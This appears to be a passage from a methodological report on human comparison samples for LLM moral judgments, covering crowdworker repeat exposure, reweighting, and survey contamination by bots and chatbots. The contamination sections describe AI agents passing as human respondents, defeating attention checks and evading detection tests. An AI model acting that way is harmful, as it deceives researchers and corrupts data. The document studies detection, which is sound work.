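The categories are unreliable. If the whole pool of crowdworkers were evenly divided on a story, a random sample of 25 would still produce a "yes" or a "no" about 23% of the time. A skewed pool adds another error. An action that 56% of the country accepts counts as ambiguous, but it would count as a "yes" if acceptance among crowdworkers were 8 points higher.

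To measure people's reactions to a factor, Nie and colleagues took the average share of "yes" answers for stories with that factor and subtracted the average for stories with its opposite. They did the same for each model, using the probability it gave to "yes" instead of the share of "yes" answers.

| Factor | People's usual reaction | Models' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect rather than a means | More permissible | No clear preference in any model |
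| Harm requires personal force, such as pushing | Less permissible | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 reacted as people do |
| The action also saves the person who takes it | More permissible | GPT-4 and ChatGPT leaned the other way |
| The victims would have been harmed anyway | More permissible | Strongest in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude v1 |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it depends less on who the human participants were. Each comparison of people's reactions uses up to 1,550 answers across the 62 stories, whereas each story's category is based on 25 answers. If the crowd is too permissive by about the same amount in every story, the subtraction removes the error.

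The trolley example from earlier in the section shows the difference for a single model. Suppose a model accepts the death 55% of the time when it is a side effect and 35% of the time when it is a means. Its opinion alignment score is 0.99 against the crowdworkers and 0.91 against the country. Its acceptance falls by 20 points between the two cases, the same as in both samples.

MoCa does not isolate each factor as cleanly as an experiment that changes one detail of one story. Stories that involve personal force may also differ from the others in who is at risk or how many people die. People and models read the same stories, so the comparison between them is fair, but a difference in their reactions may come from something other than the named factor. MoCa's calculation comes from conjoint analysis, a method for experiments that vary several features at once, and Coppock and colleagues' 27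 experiments included no conjoint experiments. Crowdworkers who have seen a dilemma before may also react to it less strongly.

A model can react to changes in a story exactly as people do and still be far too permissive, for example if it approved of harmful acts 30 percentage points more often than people in every story. Researchers who want to know whether a model approves of the same things as the public therefore need a sample whose approval rates match the public's. Researchers who study only reactions can use crowdworkers with more confidence if they also record religion, age and politics and recruit enough people to see whether these groups react differently.

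## Repeat exposure to the same moral dilemmas among crowdworkers

Many crowdworkers are non-naïve participants, meaning that they have already seen the dilemma or experiment that a study presents, though researchers usually assume they have not. In ordinary MTurk samples, more than half of participants said they had seen the trolley problem before, and there is some evidence that such samples react to it less strongly than newcomers do.

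### How the same people end up in so many studies

In *The Internet's hidden science factory* (2015), Marder and Fritz describe a woman in Mississippi who had completed roughly 20,000 academic surveys in five years, or more than 300 a month. In *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* (2017), Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci report that the median MTurk worker said they had taken part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month, around half her rate. This median probably overstates what a typical worker does, because it comes from a survey, which busy workers are more likely to answer.

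Some of these studies probably include trolley problems. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 behavioural science papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported original studies.

A few workers do a large share of the academic tasks. In an analysis published in 2014, researchers pooled records from 132 studies on MTurk and found that the most active tenth of the 7,498 workers had completed 41% of the 16,408 tasks. They also surveyed 300 workers, and a quarter of those who answered came from this most active tenth. They added 20 people from the most active 1% and asked everyone which well-known experiments they had encountered. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* notes that 85% of the most active 1% said they had seen the trolley problem, although this group contained only 33 people. Workers seem to learn what studies contain more by taking part than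 through gossip, since only about 13% had ever seen an online discussion of a study's contents.

*The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many people a research group could reach. It used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch contained about half the fish in the lake.

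Two surveys that ran on MTurk at the same time in 2015 show the arithmetic. One had 9,950 participants, the other had 3,014, and 1,839 people took both:

number of available workers = 9,950 × 3,014 ÷ 1,839 ≈ 16,300

The formula assumes that people who take one survey are no more likely to take the other. Keen workers are more likely to take both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

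For their main estimate, Stewart and colleagues applied a version of the method that allows workers to join and leave to 114,460 sessions from seven laboratories between 2012 and 2015. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months, and it took about seven months for half of them to leave and be replaced. More than a third of the workers had taken part in studies for more than one laboratory. Studies with few places drew on a smaller pool of about 3,400 workers, probably because the most active workers took the places first.

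Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, argue that many more people were available to recruit on MTurk. The study came from TurkPrime, now CloudResearch, which sold tools for recruiting MTurk workers and so had an interest in showing that the site had not run out of participants. Its records showed at least 80,000 American workers a year, more than half of them new, but 5.7% of workers completed 42% of the tasks.

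Robinson and colleagues mainly blame a filter that most researchers used, which admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating. The filter excluded about a third of workers. Yet when Robinson and colleagues ran a study without it, only seven of about 250 participants had completed fewer than 100 tasks, and 63% had completed at least 5,000. Removing the filter was therefore not enough to bring in newcomers, and researchers had to set a maximum level of experience.

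### What happens the second time

*Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct test of repeat exposure. The same people completed 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. Effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially among people who then saw the other version of the experiment. Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci add that the reduction was larger when less time had passed between rounds.

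Many experiments depend on each person seeing only one version of a dilemma, so that they judge it by itself. If a crowdworker said last week that it was acceptable to turn a trolley towards one person, and is now asked about pushing a man off a bridge, they may notice that both acts trade one life for five and may adjust the second answer to fit the first.

Work by Rand and colleagues (2014) on cooperation suggests that experience may also change behaviour more gradually. In a typical cooperation game, each player earns more by keeping money than by putting it into a shared pot, but everyone does better if all contribute. Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci report that over a series of such games on MTurk, workers' intuitive choices shifted from cooperating towards whatever paid them most. Workers may have learned from earlier games that selfish choices earn more.

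But half the workforce changed every seven months, so turnover may explain some of the shift. Researchers also dispute whether quick decisions reveal intuition, because many participants in the key experiments missed the time limit. If the learning explanation is right, a reference sample of experienced workers would make people in general look less cooperative than they are.

Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci report that in many common tasks from cognitive psychology, such as those that measure reaction times, people get better with practice but the difference between conditions remains. Remembering such a task gives participants little reason to change their answers. But a moral dilemma measures only the participant's opinion, and remembering another version of the dilemma can directly affect that opinion.

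### Newcomers and regulars on the trolley problem

Robinson and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on moral dilemmas. They asked some participants about turning the trolley and others about pushing a bystander in front of it. They ran the experiment twice, about a year apart. Each time they compared newcomers, who had completed fewer than 50 tasks, to a sample recruited with the usual filter (called regulars below).

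| Sample | Had seen the dilemma | Would turn the trolley | Would push the bystander | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars, first study | 63.8% | 74.0% | 25.6% | 48.4 |
| Newcomers, first study | 14.0% | 92.2% | 18.7% | 73.5 |
| Regulars, second study | 75.5% | 74.0% | 25.7% | 48.3 |
| Newcomers, second study | 9.9% | 83.3% | 21.9% | 61.4 |

Newcomers distinguished more sharply between the two acts in both studies. The difference was statistically significant in the first study but not in the second, which had fewer participants. The two results are still compatible, and combining them, with more weight on the larger study, gives a gap about 21 points wider among newcomers, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 32.

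It is less clear that familiarity caused the difference. If it were the only cause, the first study would imply a gap of about 81 points among people new to the dilemma and only 30 among those who had seen it, and the second would imply gaps of 63 and 43 points, respectively. The drop in the first study seems too large for familiarity alone to explain, so chance or differences between the people probably contributed.

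The two groups also differed in other ways. In the first study, 54% of newcomers were Christian, compared with 38% of regulars, and 31% were Democrats, compared with 48% of regulars. If religious people are less willing to sacrifice one person for five, that could help explain why fewer newcomers would push the bystander, but not why more of them would turn the trolley.

Carelessness probably contributed too. In the first study, about 12% of regulars but only 4% of newcomers answered a personality questionnaire so inconsistently that they might have been choosing at random. If all these respondents also answered the dilemma at random, that would account for about 6 points of the 25-point difference between the two gaps. The groups did about equally well on attention checks, perhaps because regulars have learned to spot them.

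Comparing people in the same sample who had seen the dilemma with those who had not would separate these explanations better, though it would rely on participants' memories. Robinson and colleagues have published their data, so others could attempt this comparison.

The difference is large enough to affect how well a model seems to agree with people. A model that matched the first study's newcomers exactly on both questions would score 1 on opinion alignment with them and 0.87 with the regulars. In the second study, the same comparison would give 1 and 0.93.

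Familiarity does not always weaken an effect. The studies also included the disease experiment that Stagnaro and colleagues used. In the first study, 32% of regulars and 2% of newcomers had seen it before, but changing the wording from lives saved to deaths had nearly the same effect on both groups (29 and 31 points). Regulars chose the certain outcome over the gamble more often under both wordings, by 16 and 19 points. So even when regulars respond to a change in wording much as newcomers do, they may be a poor guide to how many people prefer each option.

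In a master's thesis at Duke University, Rehren (2020) found that judgments about sacrificing one person to save others were about as stable over time as answers to two general questionnaires on morality. Meeting such a dilemma once therefore doesn't seem to make people's judgments unusually changeable. But the way dilemmas are presented can still affect people who have long been familiar with them. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* cites a study in which the order of the dilemmas influenced even philosophers who claimed expertise on them.

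### Other panels and today's platforms

Members of commercial opt-in panels have seen fewer of these experiments. In *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Robinson and colleagues compared MTurk with Prime Panels, CloudResearch's collection of online panels. The panel members reported less exposure to classic tasks and showed larger effects, but only after the researchers removed people who failed a screening task. Several of the researchers worked for CloudResearch, which sold access to both groups.

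Long-standing members of a probability panel have much less practice with surveys than crowdworkers. In six years, Pew panelists who joined in 2014 completed about a third as many surveys as the median MTurk worker reported completing in one month. Pew mostly asks about public affairs, so its panelists would seldom see a trolley problem in a Pew survey. Members of panels that run many academic experiments, such as NORC's AmeriSpeak, are more likely to have seen one.

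Panel conditioning could still affect their moral opinions. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* describes a hypothesis that repeated questions make people think harder about an issue, so their opinions become firmer and more consistent. Pew's test of conditioning did not cover moral judgments.

The figures on familiarity with the trolley problem all describe MTurk before 2020, and the share of participants who know it on Prolific or Connect today could be higher or lower. Like MTurk, both platforms let people take many studies. Stagnaro and colleagues' less representative samples also had more experienced participants, as one would expect if a core group of regulars still completes many of the studies.

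Since 2016, Prolific has let researchers select participants by how many studies they have completed. *New prescreening filter* (Damer, 2016) gives "less than 10 studies" as an example. The filter is useful, but it can count only studies hosted on Prolific. This limit matters more now that MTurk has closed, because someone who completed thousands of studies there would look like a beginner on a new platform. CloudResearch's *Connect* invites MTurk researchers to move to its platform, and some workers have presumably moved too.

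The closure also removed a safeguard against repeat exposure. Researchers could use TurkPrime to share lists of MTurk workers who had already done an experiment and exclude them from later ones. Those lists identify workers by MTurk account number, so they are of little use for recognising the same people on Prolific or Connect.

### What newly written scenarios can repair

If a human reference for language models consists of famous dilemmas, its answers partly reflect what participants remember from earlier studies. The remedies suggested for experiments don't fully solve this. *Watch out for the experienced study participant*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports advice from Chandler and colleagues to track participants' histories, use new materials and recruit larger samples. Larger samples make a weakened effect easier to detect. Detecting an effect that is a third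 smaller, for example, takes about 2.25 times as many people. But the estimated effect would still be a third too small, and the model would be compared with that estimate.

New materials are more promising, as research on the cognitive reflection test suggests. In one of the test's questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. When researchers gave 100 MTurk workers the original questions and new ones with the same structure, more experienced workers did better on the original questions (a correlation of .23 between experience and score) but not on the new ones (.04). Scores on the two versions still correlated at .79, so familiarity had raised some scores, but the original questions still ranked workers in a similar order to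 the new ones.

New moral scenarios should likewise prevent people from repeating a remembered answer, but they may work less well if the old dilemma is easy to recognise. Most people who have seen the trolley problem would recognise it with a runaway lorry in place of the trolley, and they could apply the same reasoning. A scenario about a hospital budget or a flood warning could raise the same conflict less obviously, though it would also introduce other considerations. To test whether familiarity affects answers, researchers could randomly give half the sample the famous dilemma and half the new one, then compare regulars with newcomers on each. If regulars and newcomers differ only on the famous dilemma, familiarity is the likely reason.

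This is less of a problem for Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, because workers wrote most of the rules and short scenarios specifically for these datasets. The 464 scenarios used to test GPT-3.5 came from published psychology papers, so regular crowdworkers may recognize some of them, but few are as famous as the trolley problem.

New scenarios also become familiar to crowdworkers as studies reuse them. Ten studies with about 730 participants each would use up a pool of 7,300 people if nobody took part twice. New scenarios don't change who takes part, either. If regulars are less religious and more often Democrats than newcomers, as they were in Robinson and colleagues' first study, their answers will reflect that even when the scenarios are new to them. Limiting how many highly experienced people can take part addresses both problems, although the newcomers who replace them are still volunteers.

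## Bots, fraud and language models answering paid surveys

New scenarios stop participants from repeating remembered answers but not from asking a chatbot. Chatbot use is an especially serious problem for research that compares models with people. Careless or dishonest answers usually distort a sample in ways that have little to do with the model under test, but answers copied from a language model make the human reference more similar to language models. A model can then seem to agree with people because it wrote some of their answers.

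### If a model supplies 30% of the answers

Suppose half of the people in a sample consider an act acceptable, and a chatbot calls it acceptable 70% of the time. The chatbot's opinion alignment score is 0.80. Now suppose 30% of the participants, who are as divided as the rest, submit the chatbot's answer instead of their own. The share who appear to accept the act rises to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70%, or 56%, and the chatbot's score rises to 0.86, although nobody's opinion has changed.

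The general rule is:

measured distance = (1 − share of answers taken from the model) × true distance

This also holds for questions with several ordered options, because replacing 30% of the answers with the model's moves the sample's answer distribution 30% of the way to the model's.

The same process can lower the score of a model that nobody consulted. If a second model calls the act acceptable 30% of the time, its score should also be 0.80, but it gets 0.74 against the altered sample. The two models are equally far from people's real answers, yet the popular one now scores 0.12 higher. The majority label can also change. If 45% of people really accept the act, the altered sample shows 52.5%.

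When a model answers part of a survey meant for people, its correlation with the average ratings rises most on lists of similar acts. On the earlier list of fairly serious wrongs, the human averages had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the model's errors had one of 1 point, so the correlation was .51. If the model had supplied 30% of the ratings, the averages would contain 30% of its errors, and the correlation would be about .84.

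### Careless people, impostors, pasted text and programs

The effect of bad survey data on a model's score depends on where the answers come from, though researchers often blame "bots" for all of it. Careless people click without reading, which usually makes a model that gives firm answers look worse. Impostors claim a false age, party or country, but may read every question and answer it sincerely. Other participants are who they say they are but paste in text from a chatbot.

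Programs that complete whole surveys are either scripted bots or AI agents. Scripted bots, which have existed for decades, fill in answers with little regard to the questions. AI agents use a language model to operate the browser, read the questions and answer sensibly. Scripted bots mostly add noise to a sample, while AI agents and text pasted from a language model make the sample's answers more similar to those of models.

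Many supposed bots have turned out to be people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper concluding that fewer than 3% of its MTurk responses came from humans. Justin Sulik objected that the paper had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as signs of a bot.

In studies run between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman and colleagues investigated MTurk accounts with a history of providing poor data. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that real people were behind the accounts. The researchers also found Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells samples and tools for screening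 them, but video interviews are strong evidence that a respondent is human.

For moral data, such impostors cause a different error than bots do. A sample labelled American may contain the opinions of people who live elsewhere, and weighting can't correct this.

### Westwood's program and the search for others like it

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a program could pass as a human respondent. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. These checks still catch careless people, but passing them is no longer evidence that a respondent is human.

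The program never endorsed two statements in a questionnaire about the wish to cause chaos, probably because of the safety training of the model behind it. This failure matters for research on values because programs like this could make a sample look better behaved than people are, and more like models with similar training.

Westwood acknowledges that there is no precise measure of how common such programs are. Litman says an agent that takes its owner's survey is like someone taking money from a piggy bank, while one that gets through a commercial platform's defences is like someone robbing a bank vault.

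Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for bots and AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged MTurk responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the researchers had take the survey scored higher than people on nearly all measures of quality.

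Differences among human respondents were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using models for help. Panels that recruit their own members gave the best data, followed by mixed suppliers and then marketplaces.

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific paid for this study and built the detection tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work there, and a third used to advise the company. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, and objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has since written that the threat seems "more hypothetical than empirical", in a letter where he also advertises a refund of twice the cost of any response from an AI agent.

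In a validation test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, 25 from each, so the test is weak evidence of how well the tool detects agents of other designs. The finding about the quality of human responses also favours Prolific, though Stagnaro and colleagues' results do too.

### Seven platforms and a human comparison group

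In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates of possible AI respondents. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed, and counted any respondent who failed at least one of them as possible AI.

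The most effective test checked for unnatural typing and pasting. Other tests used hidden instructions that only a program would read, or questions that a model can answer but almost no person can.

| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
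| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Some of these failures are false positives, meaning that a real person failed a test. If 2.4% of real people fail and every agent does, the share of agents is:

share of agents = (share who failed − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%)

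That gives about 3.7% for Prolific, 8.6% for Connect and 40% for MTurk. The Prolific rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate, so Prolific may have had no agents. The formula probably overstates the number of agents on every platform, because people at home can look up answers or paste text more easily than people sitting near a research assistant. If 6% of honest people at home fail at least one test, false positives account for all of Prolific's 3.7%.

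### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Gordon and colleagues mainly checked for signs that software was controlling the respondent's browser. A person who opens a chatbot in another window and pastes its reply would pass that check but could fail a typing test. Prolific has a separate check for written answers that participants produce with AI. Gordon and colleagues also found evidence of AI use, especially on written or difficult questions.

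Counting everyone who fails at least one of several tests also raises the total. On Prolific, the typing test alone flagged 1.5% of participants, close to Gordon and colleagues' figure of at most 1%. Adding the other four tests raised the total flagged to 6%.

Different tests also flag different participants. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study on Prolific in which 16 participants typed a keyword that appeared only in text invisible to humans. Only two of them also got a suspicious score from a standard bot detector.

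The MTurk samples also differed. Gordon and colleagues used respondents with high approval ratings. The 41% in the other study comes from only 100 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 31% to 51%. Both studies found MTurk to be by far the worst source.

Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has begun to detect fully autonomous agents, which it estimates at less than 0.1% of its traffic. This is far below the 10.8% of Connect respondents who failed a test, but it excludes people who use AI for help and any agents the company missed, and CloudResearch has an interest in reporting a low number.

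Fully autonomous agents seem to be rare on Prolific and probably uncommon on Connect. Zhang and colleagues caught every agent whose designers did not know the tests. They never caught an agent designed with full knowledge of the tests, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. Cost will deter such fraud less as models become cheaper.

### The dispute over contamination

Westwood's paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and set off a series of replies. Van der Stigchel and colleagues wrote that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because the response times looked unusual. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with results from a similar task done offline and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. Van der Stigchel's group conceded the point in *Online behavioral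 studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but added videos of bots completing three typical experiments. Researchers therefore need a human comparison group before they treat odd behaviour as a sign of AI. More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues discarded.

Westwood and Frederick also replied to Van der Stigchel and colleagues. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI, and concluded that contamination was "real and substantial".

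Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work confuses three things: people who use a model for help, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that keep up an account on a platform without human involvement. They argue that Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but not that it can keep up an account, which would require a credible account history and escaping checks across many surveys. They also argue that Westwood and Frederick's rate is probably inflated, because there is no sign that the pair first took the usual steps to discourage AI use. They add that neither paper discloses enough for others to check it. PNAS rejected the letter in May 2026, and the critics published it themselves.

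Gordon is one of the critics, and Rothschild once advised Prolific. Barari works at NORC, which sells a probability panel and could gain from distrust of opt-in samples, so the critics don't all have the same interests.

The critics are right that the three cases need different evidence. Their point about inflated rates is weaker for existing datasets, because many researchers took no steps against AI use, and the relevant rate for those researchers' data is the one found in surveys without safeguards. The complaint about secrecy applies to both sides, since Westwood withholds code and Prolific withholds its detection tool. Both have some excuse, because publishing the code or the tool would help people cheat.

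Account histories also protect less well against a genuine member who lets an AI agent answer the surveys. Zhang and colleagues found that one commercial agent passed all five tests in a third of the runs in which a person assisted it, though a flaw in the survey's design may have helped it pass.

### Written answers with a chatbot's help

There is much stronger evidence that people use language models to help with paid tasks than that autonomous agents complete the tasks on their own. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model.

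Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023; journal version 2025). They trained a classifier on summaries from before chatbots and on summaries by OpenAI's models, and estimated that about a third of the new summaries came from a model. In a second round with 720 people, the estimate was 28% without restrictions. It fell to 16% when they asked people directly not to use a model and either showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. Only asking people to use their own words had little effect.

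Estimates of model use depend heavily on the method. In the unrestricted group, the classifier estimated model use at 28%, but only 16% of participants admitted it, and 11% left near-certain evidence, such as finishing impossibly fast. Across the whole second round, 31 people left such evidence, and 11 of them admitted using a model. The summaries that the classifier attributed to models were much more alike than the rest. Moral opinions written by models would probably also be more alike, which would hide disagreement among participants.

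These figures date from 2023 and concern a tedious task on which a model has an obvious advantage. People need less help to say what they think about lying to a friend. But *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants had used a model to answer survey questions that ask for a written reply, most commonly because they needed help to express their thoughts. The participants were recruited on Prolific, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024).

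The 34% is a share of people who have ever done this, not a share of answers. About a quarter of the participants used models sometimes and fewer than a tenth very often, so the example in which a model supplies 30% of the answers probably overstates the problem for an ordinary survey. Having a chatbot polish an opinion also contaminates the data less than asking it for one.

Some groups reported using AI more than others, including men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people new to Prolific. This could bias comparisons between groups. Suppose a model's values are 0.30 away from Republicans' and 0.20 away from Democrats', and it writes 40% of the Republicans' answers and 20% of the Democrats'. The measured distances would be 0.18 and 0.16, so the results would hide most of the model's political slant. Researchers who recruit newcomers to avoid people who already know the trolley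 problem may also get more AI-written answers.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with text from language models. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. If participants use a chatbot to answer such questions, the public will look kinder and less emotional than it is.

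### Justifications, ratings and older data

Written justifications are the moral data most at risk of chatbot contamination, because using a chatbot saves participants effort. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as highest risk and studies with supervision or identity checks as lower risk. A project like Social Chemistry 101, which paid workers to write rules of thumb, would be much harder to protect from chatbot-written answers now. According to the article, contaminated answers can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then match contaminated human references even better.

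People are less likely to use a chatbot for quick ratings, since clicking on a scale takes less time than asking one. But an AI agent that takes the whole survey will fill in the ratings too, so ratings are safer only where such agents are rare.

Zhang and colleagues found that suspect responses can change the average rating on a moral question. They asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed an AI-detection test gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the suspect responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. The question was unusually sensitive to suspect responses because people who use AI on surveys have a reason to call it ethical. Ratings of theft or cruelty would probably change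 much less.

The safest data were collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they contain hardly any chatbot text. Examples are Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS, the moral foundations vignettes and the Pew surveys in OpinionQA. These datasets can still contain careless answers and answers from impostors.

The newer ratings from Prolific and Connect lack that protection. Dillion and colleagues' 2026 study offers a way to check for contamination, because its Connect workers rated 72 scenarios that earlier participants had rated. If the new averages are closer to the models' ratings than the old ones are, contamination is one possible reason, along with changes in opinion and differences between the samples.

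### What random selection protects against

Random selection is a strong defence against impostors and autonomous agents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* points out that cheaters cannot sign themselves up for a sample drawn at random. Each false account would need its own invitation. Panel members also have less to gain from automation than crowdworkers, because they receive far fewer surveys. Westwood has suggested that researchers may have to return to samples drawn from postal addresses, or to students.

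Screening an opt-in sample is a poor substitute for recruiting a representative one. In November 2024, Pew Research Center collected 11,114 responses from the Lucid marketplace and tested three screens. Of the respondents, 82% passed trap questions, 52% passed CloudResearch's automated screening, and only 36% matched an official voter record. With pass rates this different, the screens cannot all be identifying the same respondents as bogus, and matching to voter records also removes real people who are not registered.

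Written answers, which researchers have recommended for exposing bogus respondents, have also become less reliable. Pew's coders at first classed answers that were probably written by AI as relevant replies, and Pew later added a separate category for them.

Much less is known about how often members of probability panels ask a chatbot for help. They answer mostly online without supervision, so nothing stops them. The risk is probably small for the multiple-choice questions that make up OpinionQA and larger for written answers. Researchers could measure chatbot use by giving a probability panel the typing and pasting tests they have used on Prolific and MTurk.

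Even a perfect panel would include people whose opinions chatbots have influenced. Rilla and colleagues call these indirect effects "spillover" and count them as contamination. In a study of what the public thinks today, they are better treated as part of public opinion. Someone who changed their mind about euthanasia after discussing it with a chatbot now holds the new opinion, and a model that matches it agrees with them.

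## Reweighting: the Xbox election poll and the US vaccine surveys

Probability panels are expensive, so many researchers recruit volunteers and weight their answers to make the sample resemble the population. Weighting a poll of Xbox users, most of them young men, produced an accurate estimate of the 2012 American presidential vote. In May 2021, two very large surveys overstated by 14 and 17 percentage points the share of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine, although the organisers had weighted both.

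### Post-stratification, raking and multilevel models

With a random sample, researchers can correct for unequal chances of selection. If they invited people in one region at half the usual rate, they count each respondent from that region twice. With volunteers, they have to estimate each person's chance of being in the sample by comparing the sample with the population, as *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains.

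Post-stratification is the simplest method. The researcher divides the population into groups, averages the answers within each group, and combines the averages in the right proportions:

estimate = sum over groups of (share of population × average answer in the sample)

Suppose the groups are people with and without a degree, and the question is whether some act is acceptable.

| | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Approve of the act |
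|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% |
| Degree | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 60% |

- In the population, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48% approve.
- In the unweighted sample, 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54% approve.
- After weighting, the sample gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48% again.

The correction is perfect because the people without a degree in the sample think like other people without a degree. Those who sign up for online surveys may be untypical, and perhaps 55% of them approve. The unweighted figure is then 58.5% and the weighted one 57%, so 9 of the 10.5 points of error remain. In general:

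error after weighting = sum over groups of (share of population × gap between sampled members and all members)

Here that is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. A model that approves of the act 57% of the time would have an opinion alignment score of 1 with the weighted sample and 0.91 with the population.

Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because 300 people in every 1,000 now stand for 60% of the population. The weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted one of this size:

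effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If 300 of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 2 and the other 700 have a weight of 0.57, the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ (300 × 2² + 700 × 0.57²), or about 700. The margin of error rises from about 3.1 to 3.7 points, whether or not the weights have removed any bias.

Post-stratification on several characteristics requires population figures for every combination, such as women under 30 without a degree. Raking needs only a separate total for each characteristic. Suppose a sample of 100 has 60 men, 40 of them with a degree, and 40 women, 30 of them with a degree. In the population, half are men and 40% have a degree. The researcher first scales the men down and the women up until each sex makes up half of the sample, then scales the graduates down to 40%. That second step lowers the women's share, because a larger share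 of them are graduates, and men now make up 53%. The researcher then adjusts for sex and education again. After this second round, both totals are within a tenth of a point of their targets.

With many characteristics, most combinations have few respondents or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) fills these gaps with a statistical model, in four steps:

1. List every combination of characteristics and find how many people in the population have it.
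2. Fit a model that predicts a person's answer from their characteristics.
3. Use the model to predict the average answer for every combination, including those with no respondents.
4. Weight each prediction by the size of its group and add them up.

The model is called multilevel because it pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. If only five people from Vermont answered and all of them approved, the model would put approval in Vermont slightly above the prediction for similar people elsewhere, rather than at 100%.

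*Know your population and know your model* (2019) applies the method to a sample of psychology students, using gender and field of study to estimate anxiety about maths among all undergraduates at a simulated university. The risk is fairly low because the university has records of both characteristics and the sample contains people of each kind. Extending the students' answers to retired people would be much riskier, because the sample contains no information about how retired people differ.

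### An accurate estimate from Xbox users

For 45 days before the 2012 election, a poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform asked users how they would vote. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) describes how the four researchers adjusted the answers. Two of them worked for Microsoft.

The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

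Before their first poll, participants gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These characteristics form 176,256 combinations. There were only about two participants per combination on average, so averaging the answers within each one would have been useless. Wang and colleagues instead used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), and took the size of each group from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

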